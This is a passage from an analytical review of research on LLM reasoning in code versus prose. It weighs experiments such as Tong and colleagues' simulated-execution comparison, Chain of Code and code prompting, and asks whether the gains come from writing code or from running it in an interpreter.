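More variety may be what is needed when repeated samples share a mistake. In *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation*, Wang, Cassano and colleagues (2024) noticed that a model asked repeatedly for a program often returned small variations on one wrong idea. Their method, PlanSearch, varies the idea before writing any code. The model lists several observations about the problem in English, and the system forms combinations of up to two of them. The model derives further observations from each combination, then combines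 these in the same way into a plan. It also writes a second plan, assuming the first is wrong. It then turns the plans into pseudocode and finally into Python.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 55.6 percent of the competitive programming problems in LiveCodeBench in at least one of 200 ordinary samples. PlanSearch raised this to 77.0 percent. But a single attempt often became less likely to succeed, because the method spreads its attempts over more ideas, many of them bad. It therefore needs a way to pick out the good programs, and here it used the problems' public tests. After this filtering, 20 attempts did as well as 200 unfiltered ones. o1-mini, an early reasoning model, improved only from 90.8 to 91.3 percent, so current reasoning models may already do much of this search themselves.

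In another of their experiments, GPT-4o-mini wrote five plans for each of 75 problems and 25 programs for each plan. For a given plan, the success rate tended towards either 0 or 100 percent, so success depended mostly on which English plan the model had written before it began coding. The entropy of the programs can't show this, because it also counts differences in wording.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, found something similar inside single chains of thought. They measured entropy at over a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote on AIME problems, and more than half had almost no entropy. The most uncertain tokens included words such as "however", "suppose" and "since", which often open a new line of reasoning, while the most certain included word endings and fragments of code. Raising the temperature only at the uncertain tokens improved accuracy, and lowering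 it there reduced accuracy. In reinforcement learning, updating a 32-billion-parameter model on only the most uncertain 20 percent of tokens beat updating it on all of them by 11 points on AIME 2025. These were prose traces, so the experiment doesn't compare the two media. But it suggests that some of the variation that makes prose less predictable than code comes from choices between lines of reasoning.

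Uniformity therefore helps when it comes from removing slips in carrying out a sound plan. An interpreter removes arithmetic slips, which tend to produce different wrong answers, so the resulting agreement is some evidence that the answer is right. But an interpreter can't remove a misreading, such as the missing "but not by both". Every program may repeat the misreading, in which case ten matching answers are little better evidence than one. Sampling more programs from the same plan is unlikely to expose the mistake, but a different plan or a different model might. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) reports that errors a model repeats across all its samples don't become rarer as models grow, but often differ between models. Its detector caught more of these errors when it also used a second model's internal activations.

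## Does the gain come from writing code or from running it?

A program of thought differs from a chain of thought in two ways. The model writes its reasoning in code instead of natural language, and an interpreter carries out the steps instead of the model. When a program of thought is more accurate, the higher accuracy doesn't show which change mattered.

Researchers still compare reasoning with runnable code to reasoning in prose alone. *Code-enabled language models can outperform reasoning models on diverse tasks* (2025) presents a method in which a model reasons over several turns in a mixture of prose and code that it can run. To measure what the code contributes, the paper also tests plain chain of thought, keeping the same technique for learning from examples. Accuracy drops by a large margin, but this change removes both the code and the interpreter, so the result doesn't show how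 much of the gain comes from each.

A third condition, simulated execution, in which the model writes a program and works out its output itself, can separate the effect of writing code from the effect of running it. This condition differs from prose reasoning only in the language of the trace, and from running the same program in Python only in what executes it.

### Three routes to an answer

Tong and colleagues (ICML 2026) compared three routes to an answer. On the first, the prompt forbids code, and the model reasons in prose and answers. On the second, the model writes a Python function, reasons in words about what the function does with the given input, and answers. On the third, Python runs the function from the second route. Since the second and third routes share one program, any difference between their results must come from whether the model or Python executes it.

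In the earlier counting problem, the first route would be the paragraph about multiples of 15. The second would be the loop followed by the model's own account of the final value of `count`, and the third would be the loop followed by Python's output.

The 40 tasks come from CLRS-30 (a benchmark of textbook algorithms), NP-Hard-Eval and a set that Tong and colleagues wrote. They include arithmetic, sorting, string matching, geometry, graph problems and optimisation, and each has one correct answer that software can check. Six models attempted each of the 1,113 problems with three random seeds, which gives 20,034 cases with a result on all three routes. The models were Codestral, Mixtral-8x22B, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini Flash 2.0 and Gemini Flash 2.5, all small or old by the standards of late 2026.

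| Trace | Executor | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | Model | 17.21% |
| Code | Model | 17.37% |
| Code | Python | 48.84% |

Switching from prose to code added 0.15 percentage points when the model still executed the code itself, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.30 to +0.61. Running the same code in Python added 31.47 points, with an interval from 29.20 to 33.71. Both intervals come from resampling whole problems, so that repeated attempts at one problem don't count as independent evidence.

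The pattern holds for each model. Running the code in Python added between 23.5 points (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 36.9 points (Codestral), while switching from prose to simulated code changed scores by between −1.2 and +0.8 points. The gap between the model and Python also widened as Tong and colleagues made the problems harder, for instance by adding digits to the numbers.

### Inside the 31 points

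Let C be the event that the program gives the right answer when Python runs it. If Python is the executor, the chance of an error is just P(not C). If the model is the executor, it can go wrong in two ways. It can get a wrong result from a program that works, with probability e, or it can fail to rescue a program that doesn't work. If it rescues such a program with probability r, then

error with simulation = P(C) · e + P(not C) · (1 − r)

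Subtracting P(not C), the error with Python, leaves

difference = P(C) · e − P(not C) · r

The first term is the share of cases in which only Python was right, and the second is the share in which only the simulation was right. Tong and colleagues report 33.08 percent for the first and 1.61 percent for the second, and the difference is the 31.47 points. With the two accuracies, these figures determine the whole table:

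| | Simulation right | Simulation wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python right | 15.76% | 33.08% | 48.84% |
| Python wrong | 1.61% | 49.55% | 51.16% |
| Total | 17.37% | 82.63% | 100% |

So e is 33.08 / 48.84, or about 0.68, which means that when a model's program gave the right answer, the model got the program's result wrong about two times in three. And r is 1.61 / 51.16, or about 0.03, so the model reached the right answer in only about 3 percent of the cases where its program failed.

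Even that 3 percent probably overstates how often a model notices a flaw in its code and works around it. Tong and colleagues point out that the figure includes programs that crashed, and that the model may have ignored the program and answered from the question. In their analysis, most of the failed programs gave wrong answers rather than crashing.

Other work also finds that models have trouble predicting what code will return. *ReMind* (2025) had five models write solutions to HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, and then reason step by step about the output. All of them produced working code, but none predicted its output perfectly. *CodeReasoner* (2025) is consistent with the view that execution is the weak step. In 47 of the 50 small-model failures it examined, the model correctly identified the code's purpose but made a mistake while following it, typically by losing track of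 a string or a list.

However, the figure of two in three also depends on what the programs were like. A loop over a thousand numbers is easy for Python to run but very hard to follow by hand. The interpreter also had PuLP, a library for solving optimisation problems. When a program calls such a solver, one line of the trace may replace a search of thousands of steps, and a model acting as executor has to produce the result without those steps. A model that knew it would have to execute its own program might do better with a different algorithm. In the second route, the model was told this, but the prompt also asked for a function that Python could run.

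Training can also make models better at predicting what a program will output. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) trained models on written explanations of real program runs, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct predictions of the output. The trained models used their predictions to choose among their own candidate solutions to competitive programming problems, which improved correctness by up to 5.5 percent.

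### Is the tie between prose and simulated code real?

The benefit of running the code is so large that small flaws in the experiment probably don't explain it. The finding that writing code made no difference is less certain, because a test that can't detect a difference will also show none. The results by type of task help distinguish these two possibilities.

| Tasks | Problems | Prose | Simulated code | Code run in Python |
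|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 180 | 46.2% | 47.3% | 86.2% |
| Binary search | 35 | 22.4% | 28.6% | 32.9% |
| Selection and string matching in linear time | 135 | 4.8% | 5.0% | 7.5% |
| Quadratic-time tasks, such as dynamic programming | 297 | 10.3% | 10.5% | 38.9% |
| Optimisation and routing tasks classed as NP-hard | 360 | 17.6% | 16.8% | 69.7% |
| Ten tasks in three other groups | 106 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

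The last row is strange. Its ten tasks include sorting, scheduling and finding the outline of a set of points, yet six models with three attempts per problem failed all 1,908 attempts on each route. Sorting a list takes one built-in function in Python, and models of this generation can certainly call it. More likely, the scoring software required a different answer format from the one the problems specified, or the problem statements left out something essential. The 7.5 percent for selection and string matching with Python looks suspicious for the same reason.

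Without the ten tasks, the three accuracies rise to about 19.0, 19.2 and 54.0 percent, so the ranking stays the same and the benefit of running code grows slightly. But the ten tasks count as ties between prose and simulated code, as do any other problems on which the scorer rejected good answers. Each such tie pulls the average difference between the two towards zero and makes the confidence interval too narrow.

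Low accuracy has the same effect. If a model can't solve a problem in either prose or simulated code, that problem can't be used to compare them. If half the problems were of this kind, an average difference of at most 0.61 points would mean a difference of at most about 1.2 points on the other half. That is still small, so low accuracy could hide a modest advantage for code but not a large one. Arithmetic provides the best comparison, since prose and simulation both succeed nearly half the time there, and the difference was 1.0 point.

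Binary search is the exception, with simulated code scoring 6.2 points higher than prose and only 4.3 points lower than Python. This is only one task with 35 problems, but a plausible explanation is that binary search halves the range at each step, so even a long list takes only a few steps, and a model can follow them all. If writing code helps a model that has no interpreter, it seems most likely to help with short, regular procedures like this one.

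More seriously, the second route doesn't force the model to use its program. The model writes the function, the reasoning and the answer in one uninterrupted reply, so it could ignore the function and solve the problem in prose. The two routes would then tie because they were nearly the same method. The simulation was right in 32 percent of the cases where the program worked and in 3 percent of those where it didn't. One would expect this gap if the model relied on the program, but also if some problems were simply harder than others. Swapping in a slightly altered program and checking whether the model's answer changed with it would help to distinguish the two explanations.

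The second route also includes a prose explanation of the program, so the comparison is between prose alone and code followed by prose. That comparison is fair for deciding whether to ask a model for code, but it can't show how well a model would reason in code alone.

### Translating the code back into prose

Tong and colleagues also tested the trace separately from the act of writing it. They gave a model a question alone, with the prose trace from the first route, or with a prose trace the model had produced by translating its program. If code lacked something that prose reasoning contains, the translated trace should have been less useful than the original one. They ran this test to support their theorem, which treats prose as code plus extra wording, in settings where the theorem's linear model doesn't apply.

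They ran the test on 1,000 cases for each of three models. Results were better with either kind of trace than with the question alone, and the difference between the two kinds wasn't statistically significant. They conclude that code keeps the information needed for the answer.

The results for Claude Haiku 4.5, which did worse with translated prose in every setting, are less reassuring. The settings differ in the number of example translations in the prompt:

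| Example translations | Question alone | With original prose | With translated prose | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.7% | 55.7% | 42.4% | 13.3 points |
| 1 | 32.7% | 55.7% | 45.8% | 9.9 points |
| 2 | 32.7% | 55.7% | 49.6% | 6.1 points |
| 3 | 32.7% | 55.7% | 48.5% | 7.2 points |
| 4 | 32.7% | 55.7% | 49.4% | 6.3 points |
| 5 | 32.7% | 55.7% | 50.0% | 5.7 points |
| 10 (main test) | 39.0% | 56.5% | 52.0% | 4.5 points |

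The first six of these seven rows use the same questions and the same original traces, so the rows aren't independent confirmations. The gap also shrinks as the number of examples grows, so bad translation explains at least part of it. But even in the main test, the translated trace added only 13.0 points, about three quarters of the 17.5 that the original prose added. With 1,000 questions in each condition, the margin of error on a difference is roughly four points, so the lack of a significant result doesn't rule out a real loss of this size.

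Such a loss could occur because the program has not been run. A chain of thought for the counting problem contains the numbers 333, 200, 66 and 401. The program contains none of them until it is run, and a faithful translation would read only "go through the numbers and count those that pass exactly one test". A model given this translation still has to do all the calculation. If so, the original prose is more useful because it includes work the model has already done, and the test again fails to separate the effect of the trace from that of the executor. The test therefore doesn't show whether code loses part of the reasoning or keeps all of it.

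The scores are also hard to reconcile with the main experiment. Haiku scored 23.3 percent in prose there, but 39.0 percent here from the question alone, on a random sample from the same data. The two experiments must differ in some other way, perhaps in their scoring.

### What happens with newer models

Tong and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 350 of the problems to see whether the result holds for stronger models. Python has the highest printed percentage for both models, but each route's percentage is calculated from a different total. The totals presumably depend on which answers the software could parse, as Tong and colleagues explain for a similar table of coding models. The last column below divides each route's correct answers by all 350 problems instead.

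| Model | Route | Correct / counted | As printed | Out of 350 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Prose | 149 / 350 | 42.6% | 42.6% |
| | Simulated code | 145 / 350 | 41.4% | 41.4% |
| | Code run in Python | 175 / 324 | 54.0% | 50.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Prose | 174 / 330 | 52.7% | 49.7% |
| | Simulated code | 116 / 158 | 73.4% | 33.1% |
| | Code run in Python | 107 / 138 | 77.5% | 30.6% |

For Opus, the ranking reverses depending on which total is used to calculate the scores. In the printed figures, simulated code beats prose by 21 points, and Python does slightly better than simulated code. The 21-point gap would contradict the main finding that writing code makes no difference. When the scores are calculated out of 350, prose is best by a wide margin and Python is worst.

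Neither version is a fair measure. Dividing by 350 counts every missing answer as wrong, even if the model reasoned well but used the wrong format. Dividing by the answers that could be parsed leaves out 212 of the 350 problems on the Python route but only 20 on the prose route, so the routes are scored on different sets of problems. If the problems left out were mostly hard, the printed scores for code are far too high. Depending on how many of the missing answers were right, the true score could be anywhere from 31 to 91 percent with Python and from 33 to 88 percent with simulation. Comparing only the problems with a usable answer on all three routes would settle the question, but that can't be done from the totals. The Opus results therefore provide no evidence either way.

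The GPT-5.4 results are more informative. All 350 answers counted for both prose and simulation, and the two scores differ by only four problems, in line with the main experiment. With Python, the score is 50.0 percent if all 26 missing answers were wrong and 57.4 percent if all were right. Running the code therefore raised the score by 7 to 15 points over prose. This is less than the 31-point gain for the older models, as one would expect if stronger models make fewer mistakes in their own calculations, although the set of problems is also different.

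The coding models' scores have the same problem with totals. Grok Code Fast 1 got 47.7 percent both in prose and with simulated code. Its printed score with Python is 56.0 percent, but out of all 350 problems it is 45.4 percent, just below prose. Qwen3-Coder still does better with Python, at 48.0 percent against 29.7 percent in prose. For Codestral, an original evaluation with 4,740 answers per route gave 19.9 percent in prose and 23.1 percent with simulated code. That is a larger advantage for writing code than any model showed in the 40-task analysis, so the tie may depend partly on which tasks are included.

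### Similar experiments with other tasks

Gao and colleagues had similarly separated writing code from running it in 2022. Their model scored far lower when it simulated execution than when it reasoned in prose, but they gave it no room to write out the steps. *Chain of Code* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2023) compared several executors on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 tasks that range from arithmetic to recommending films. In logic, *LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) and *Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems* (Bansal, Kurniawan and Frermann, 2025) had models translate statements into formulas. Either the model or an automatic prover called Prover9 then determined whether a conclusion followed.

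| Work | Tasks | Prose | Code or formulas, model as executor | Code or formulas, external executor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Grade-school mathematics | 65.6% | 23.2% | 72.0% |
| Tong and colleagues | Algorithms | 17.2% | 17.4% | 48.8% |
| Li and colleagues | BIG-Bench Hard | 72% | 63% | 48% |
| Bansal and colleagues, Qwen2.5 32B | Logic, 81 problems | 88.9% | 91.4% | 70.4% |

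Writing code or formulas without an external executor gives no clear advantage over prose in any of the four rows. The external executor helps a great deal in the first two rows and hurts in the other two.

Li and colleagues got this result because many of their tasks need judgements, such as whether a remark is sarcastic, that nobody knows how to write as a Python function. When Python ran the lines it could and the model supplied the results of the others, accuracy rose to 84 percent, well above what either achieved alone. They also found that simulation was 63 percent accurate when the model wrote down the values of the variables after each step, and 57 percent when it gave only the final answer. This supports the suspicion that Gao and colleagues' test of simulation was unusually harsh.

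Experiments on logic problems give conflicting results. In *LINC*, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 didn't seem to do better when they wrote formulas and judged them themselves. Using the prover raised their accuracy to 96.4 and 98.3 percent on ProofWriter, a set of artificial problems in short sentences. On FOLIO, which has more natural text, the prover helped the two weaker models, but GPT-4 scored 72.5 percent with it and 75.3 percent when reasoning in prose, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When Bansal and colleagues tested five models on a subset of FOLIO, all five scored 18 to 27 points lower with the prover than when they judged their own formulas.

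The equation for the difference between the two executors is consistent with these results, because r can be large. For Mistral 7B, Bansal and colleagues report 60.5 percent accuracy with the prover and 87.7 percent when the model judged its formulas. The prover therefore failed in 39.5 percent of cases. If the formulas were equally good in both conditions, the model must have reached the right answer in at least 27.2 of those 39.5 percentage points, so r was at least 0.69, compared with 0.03 in the algorithm experiment. Part of the reason is that a guess is more likely to be right in FOLIO, which has only three possible answers (true, false and uncertain), than in a long multiplication, where a random guess is almost never right.

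Another reason is that the model still has the original text. *LINC* gives the example of a rule that people who read books gain knowledge, and a statement that Harry read *Walden*. Unless the model's formulas include the fact that Harry is a person, the prover can't conclude that he gained knowledge. A model reading the same formulas fills in that fact itself. *DuET* (2026) applies the same idea to programs. To predict what a correct program should output on a test, it has the model reason from pseudocode, because running the generated code would reproduce any error in it, such as a wrong index.

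Background knowledge can also mislead. Bansal and colleagues tested versions of the problems with the same logic but implausible nouns. Accuracy fell by 5 to 22 points when the models judged their own formulas, but never by more than 5 points when the prover judged them. So some of the models' lead over the prover came from recognising statements that are true in the real world, though they kept a lead even on the altered problems.

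In *LINC*, GPT-4's mistakes on FOLIO depended much more on whether the model or a prover drew the conclusion than on whether the model wrote formulas first. For each pair of methods, Olausson and colleagues took the questions that at least one method got wrong and calculated how often both gave the same wrong answer. The share was between 0.52 and 0.56 when the model drew the conclusion in both methods, whether or not it had written formulas, and only 0.14 to 0.22 when one of the two used the prover.

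The way a program is written still matters. Gao and colleagues also asked for programs written as a single expression, such as `5 + 2 + 2`, instead of several lines with named quantities. Python ran both kinds, but accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 72.0 to 47.8 percent with the single expressions. Running a program helps only if the model can write a correct one, and it apparently needs intermediate steps to do that, just as it does in prose.

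### The cost of calling a tool

An agent that can call tools must also decide when to make a call, write it in the required format and use the result. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools All We Need?*, separated the effects of these demands on grade-school mathematics problems with irrelevant text added. The only tool was a calculator. GPT-4.1-mini scored 90.7 percent with ordinary chain of thought, 86.8 percent when it had to follow the tool-call format without any tool, 48.8 percent with a dummy tool that returned nothing useful, and 76.6 percent with a working calculator.

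A working calculator thus added 28 points compared with the dummy, but the model still scored 14 points lower than it had in prose. For Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-4B the net losses were 16 and 33 points. GPT-4.1-mini lost even more on the original problems, scoring 93.2 percent in prose and 75.4 percent with the calculator, so the irrelevant text wasn't the main cause. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the loss to the procedure for calling tools. Their comparison with the dummy probably exaggerates both the harm from the procedure and the benefit of the calculator, because a tool that returns nothing useful can make a model fail a problem it would have solved without the tool. The net loss doesn't depend on the dummy. Even when the calculator always returned the correct final answer, GPT-4.1-mini reached only 82.2 percent.

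Tong and colleagues avoided this problem because Python ran a finished program and its output was the answer. *VisualCoding* (2026) compared the two arrangements using programs for visual puzzles. On the benchmark TIR-Bench, running the programs directly scored 76.3 percent, giving them to the model as code it could choose to call scored 73.2 percent, and giving it the same procedures in words scored 69.4 percent. On a second benchmark, MIRA, the scores were 47.1, 44.9 and 44.4 percent. Direct execution was again the best option, but it beat words by about 7 and 3 points, rather than the earlier 31. On MIRA, most of that gain disappeared when the model could decide whether to run the code and whether to accept its result.

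## Can code help when nothing runs it?

Tong and colleagues found almost no difference between prose and simulated code, but they tested algorithmic tasks, which mostly require calculation. Other problems require little calculation but close attention to conditions and exceptions. Code has standard ways to lay these out, such as `if` statements and named variables, and this structure could help a model even if no interpreter runs the code.

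### Rewriting the question as code

In *Code Prompting Elicits Conditional Reasoning Abilities in Text+Code LLMs*, Puerto, Tutek and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on questions about rules. In their method, *code prompting*, the model first rewrites the question and the accompanying document as code, with a variable for each key entity, an `if` block for each condition, and the original sentences as comments. In a second prompt, the model receives this code and must reason and answer in English.

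Suppose people over 65 can claim an allowance unless they live abroad, and all we know about an applicant is that she is 70. The rewritten problem might be

```python
# People over 65 can claim the allowance unless they live abroad.
# The applicant is 70.
over_65 = True
lives_abroad = None
can_claim = None
if over_65 and not lives_abroad:
    can_claim = True
```

`None` marks a value that the text doesn't give. The right answer is that there isn't enough information, and the empty `lives_abroad` makes the gap easy to see. Python would wrongly set `can_claim` to `True`, because it treats `not None` as true. Code of this kind lays out the problem for the model to read and doesn't have to work as a program.

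Puerto and colleagues used three sets of questions. ConditionalQA has questions about a person's situation, to be answered using a long document. ShARC has questions about whether a rule applies. BoardgameQA has questions with conflicting rules, in versions that need one, two or three steps of reasoning. Each cell gives the F1 score out of 100, first with ordinary text and then with code. F1 penalises both wrong answers and missed ones.

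| Model | ConditionalQA | ShARC | BoardgameQA, 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 58.7 → 60.6 | 63.0 → 55.0 | 51.2 → 58.7 | 37.4 → 55.6 | 27.8 → 50.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 48.2 → 44.7 | 53.8 → 59.1 | 56.4 → 53.3 | 39.6 → 47.4 | 30.2 → 44.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 35.7 → 33.3 | 43.6 → 49.9 | 47.4 → 53.8 | 48.8 → 51.3 | 47.9 → 48.8 |

Code did better in 11 of the 15 comparisons, by 8.5 points on average, and worse in the other four, by 4.2. All three models are far weaker than current ones.

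GPT-3.5 and Mixtral made the two largest gains on three-step problems, but they started from very low scores. With ordinary text, both scored below 33, which is about what random guessing among three equally common answers would score, and both answered "not enough information" far too often. Mistral did not do this on BoardgameQA, and it gained less than a point on the three-step problems. So code may have helped partly by getting the models to give a definite answer, which is useful but not quite the same as better reasoning.

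### Which features of the code mattered

Puerto and colleagues then altered the code prompts for GPT-3.5 in several ways. The table shows how many points each version scored below the full code prompt on a separate set of development questions. The top row is the difference between two-run averages, and the other rows come from single runs.

| Version | ConditionalQA | BoardgameQA, 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps |
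|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 1.1 | 15.4 | 22.1 | 16.1 |
| Text plus a list of simple statements | 2.7 | 4.4 | 8.7 | 19.3 |
| Code translated back into English | 4.7 | 1.4 | 5.4 | 3.7 |
| Code with meaningless names | 1.6 | 6.6 | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| Unrelated code, original text in comments | 3.4 | 7.4 | 9.2 | 9.8 |
| Code without the original text | 14.0 (yes/no questions) | 16.7 | 16.2 | 5.2 |

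Since neither English version matched the code, they conclude that code syntax itself helps, but on BoardgameQA its contribution looks small. On the one-step problems, scores fell 15.4 points when ordinary text replaced the code, but only 1.4 points when the code was translated back into English. English that stated each condition separately therefore kept about nine-tenths of the gain. Even unrelated code kept about half, which suggests that some of the benefit didn't come from the code's logic. The figures for the harder problems are less certain, because GPT-3.5's score with ordinary text on the three-step problems had a standard deviation of 13.4 points over two runs.

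Removing the original text was usually the most damaging change. Puerto and colleagues also checked ten of each model's translations of ConditionalQA problems by hand. GPT-3.5 got eight completely right, Mixtral six and Mistral four, and a common error was to leave out the `if` line but keep what followed it. When the original sentence was kept as a comment, the model might still recover from such errors.

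They suggest that code helps a model keep track of which facts hold. To test this, they stopped GPT-3.5 after each sentence of its reasoning and asked about every key entity in the prompt. On ConditionalQA questions that it went on to answer correctly, it got 71 percent of these checks wrong with ordinary text and 4 percent wrong with code. The gap was also large on BoardgameQA. However, the checks weren't the same, because the model had to judge whether a fact was true with text but give the value of a variable with code. With ordinary text, GPT-3.5 also made more of these errors on questions it got right than on those it got wrong, both on ConditionalQA and on the three-step problems. If the checks measured only memory, it should have made fewer errors on the questions it got right.

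### Plans written in code

Code can also serve as an outline that the model follows in prose. In *CodePlan*, Wen, Guan and colleagues (2025) trained models to write a short plan in Python-style pseudocode before each response. To make the training data, they had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write a plan for each of about two million question-and-answer pairs from the web. Nothing runs the plans, and they don't have to be valid Python.

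In one of their examples, the question is how many digits it takes to number the pages of a 240-page book. Before the training, Mistral-7B answered 3, the number of digits in 240. After the training, it wrote a plan with a function that gives the number of digits in a page number and a loop that adds these up over all the pages. It then worked out in English that pages 1 to 9 need 9 digits, pages 10 to 99 need 180 and pages 100 to 240 need 423, for a total of 612. The plan contributed the idea of counting page by page, and the model shortened the sum by grouping pages whose numbers have the same number of digits.

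Across 13 benchmarks and three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, training with the plans gave an average relative gain of 25.1 percent over training on the same questions and answers without them. Relative gains make improvements on low scores look large. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of following instructions, Mistral-7B rose from 6.0 to 10.7 percent, a relative gain of 78 percent. On ALFWorld, a simulated household, it scored 23.2 percent before this training, 14.1 after training without plans and 23.2 after training with them, so the reported gain of 64.5 percent is no improvement over its score before training. Across the 12 benchmarks scored in percent, Mistral-7B improved by an average of about 7 percentage points.

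The more relevant comparison is with English plans, which Wen and colleagues produced in the same way. These also helped, but less. Code plans beat them by a relative 4 percent in mathematics, 6.5 percent in following instructions, and about 27 percent in both symbolic reasoning and household decisions.

Wen and colleagues also measured how well the models predicted each part of 10,000 training examples, with lower scores meaning better predictions. The English plans scored 0.351 and the code plans 0.237. The responses scored 0.337 when the models were given the English plans and 0.347 when they were given the code plans. The code plans were therefore much easier to predict and almost as useful for predicting the responses. This is some of the best evidence for the entropy argument, because both kinds of plan describe the same responses. Wen and colleagues say code has this advantage because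 it states the logic more precisely and because models see far more code than English plans in training. If the advantage comes from familiarity, developers could presumably reduce it by training models on more English plans.

They also trained models to write complete programs for Python to run. This worked best on SVAMP, a set of simple word problems. On the harder MATH problems and on MuSiQue, which asks questions about several passages of text, it did worse than training with no plans. Unexecuted code was more useful than executed code on those two datasets, at least for these small models.

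### Sharing a program between Python and the model

Chain of Code, Li and colleagues' method for combining Python and the model, splits a program between the two line by line. If Python fails on a line, the model receives the question, the earlier lines and the current values of the variables, and writes the new values. Python then continues from there. In a program that counts sarcastic remarks, for example, Python can set the counter to 0, the model can evaluate the call to `is_sarcastic`, and Python can do the addition.

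Their scores on individual BIG-Bench Hard tasks show where this helps. Python alone scored zero on 11 of the 23 tasks, and the averages below separate those 11 from the other 12. In the simulated condition, the model wrote down the variables' values after each step.

| Tasks | Prose | Simulated code | Python and model together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 tasks that Python alone could solve at least in part | 72.5% | 56.8% | 94.4% |
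| 11 tasks on which Python alone scored zero | 71.9% | 70.4% | 72.2% |

Almost all of the method's advantage over prose comes from tasks that Python can mostly handle by itself. On the others, the method, prose and simulation score about the same. One exception is Hyperbaton, which asks which of two phrases puts its adjectives in the right order. The model classified each adjective as size, colour, material and so on, and Python compared the order with a standard list. Together they scored 98 percent, against 64 for prose and 62 for simulation. On Ruin Names, which asks whether an edit to a name is funny, the combination scored 55 percent and prose 70.

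Another possible benefit of code is that one program can cover a whole kind of task, so the model doesn't need a new plan for each question. In the Web of Lies puzzles, for instance, each person says whether another person tells the truth, and a single loop can handle every puzzle. But the program had no advantage over prose here. The model solved all the puzzles when it reasoned in prose. When it simulated the program instead, it solved 96 percent if it recorded who was truthful after each step, but only 50 percent, no better than guessing, if it gave just the final answer.

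A program that works for every question is of little use if the model can't simulate it correctly. On the 12 tasks where one program fits every question, simulated code averaged 55 percent and prose 68 percent. The gap was smaller on the tasks that need a new program each time, where code averaged 72 percent and prose 77 percent. This isn't a clean test of reuse, because several of the reusable programs do long arithmetic or match brackets, which are hard to simulate.

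The example programs in the prompt mattered too. When the examples came from other tasks, the full method fell from 84 to 61 percent with text-davinci-003, while prose fell from 72 to 55. With a version of Google's PaLM 2, the method lost its 17-point lead, and both scored 47 percent.

### Altered code in training

Code may help because models are familiar with it. To study which parts of it they learn from, Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*, trained models on 120,000 programming requests with answers in ten languages, then altered the answers in 13 ways and trained again. They ran 3,331 experiments on models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. These experiments concern training on code, not reasoning in it.

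Training on code, or on an equal mix of code and English, gave the best results on 64 percent of language tasks and 86 percent of tasks in mathematics and understanding code. Changing the structure of the code did more harm than changing its meaning, especially in mathematics and code. However, the changes that Waheed and colleagues class as semantic renamed variables, replaced keywords, and removed, shuffled or rewrote comments, so many of the altered programs would still run and give the same result. The structural changes included deleting all the spaces and having GPT-4o-mini rewrite each program as pseudocode, as a flowchart, in an invented language or as numbered steps in English. These rewrites replaced much more of the text than the semantic changes did.

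The results for each format are therefore easier to interpret than the overall comparison. Outside code generation, pseudocode and flowcharts often matched or beat real code with far fewer tokens. Numbered English steps generally did worst, even though they described the same programs in the same order. Programs with misleading comments remained surprisingly useful. These results suggest that the models learned from the visible arrangement of branches and loops, and that exact syntax mattered much less, but they don't show that a trained model will reason better if it writes its own traces in this form.

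### Why algorithms may be different

These results are compatible with a tie on algorithmic tasks. When code prompts and code plans helped, the code set out the conditions or the order of the steps, and the model then reasoned in English. Tong and colleagues also let their models write prose after the program, but that prose had to work through the program's calculations, and making conditions explicit doesn't make a calculation such as long multiplication easier.

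Explicit conditions are the explanation with the most direct support, because most of the benefit on BoardgameQA remained after translation into English. A careful prose prompt could therefore provide much of it. Familiarity probably explains some of the rest. Puerto and colleagues found the largest gap between code and text when GPT-3.5 was given only one example for each type of answer, and the gap shrank as they added more. Code with one example beat text with three. A familiar format may show a model what kind of answer to produce, as examples can.

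Stronger models should need less help of this kind, since they are less likely to lose track of a condition or to misjudge when information is missing. The positive results for code at answer time come mostly from GPT-3.5, its predecessors, Mixtral, and open models with at most 13 billion parameters. Simulating code seems to reduce accuracy less as models improve. Without examples in the prompt, gpt-3.5-turbo scored 56 percent on BIG-Bench Hard in prose and 45 percent when Li and colleagues asked it to simulate any code it wrote. GPT-4 scored 78 and 75 percent. This fits the near-tie that Tong and colleagues found with newer models.

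Recent work on making code the main medium of reasoning doesn't necessarily test whether code helps without an interpreter. *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code* (2026) trains a small model to do most of its mathematical reasoning in code, and checks whether each final answer appears in the output of a program that was run. Several of the comparison models could also run code, but many of their final answers came from their prose instead.

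## What can a program do that a written-out calculation cannot?

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a stack of disks sits on the first of three pegs, with the largest disk at the bottom. The player has to move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so ten disks take 1,023. A short program prints them all:

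```python
def hanoi(n, source, target, spare):
    if n > 0:
        hanoi(n - 1, source, spare, target)
        print("disk", n, "from", source, "to", target)
        hanoi(n - 1, spare, target, source)

hanoi(10, 0, 2, 1)
```

The function moves everything above the largest disk out of the way, moves the largest disk, and puts the rest back on top of it. Changing the 10 to a 20 makes Python print 1,048,575 moves for 20 disks.

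A model that writes out the moves itself has to get every one right. With 99.9 percent accuracy per move and independent errors, as in the earlier example of simulating a loop, its chance of a perfect ten-disk solution is 0.999^1023, or about 36 percent. For 20 disks, the chance is about one in 10^455, and raising it to 50 percent would require an error rate of about one in 1.5 million moves. Because each extra disk doubles the number of moves, a model that makes a tenth as many errors can handle only about three more disks with the same chance of success.

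### Are the errors independent?

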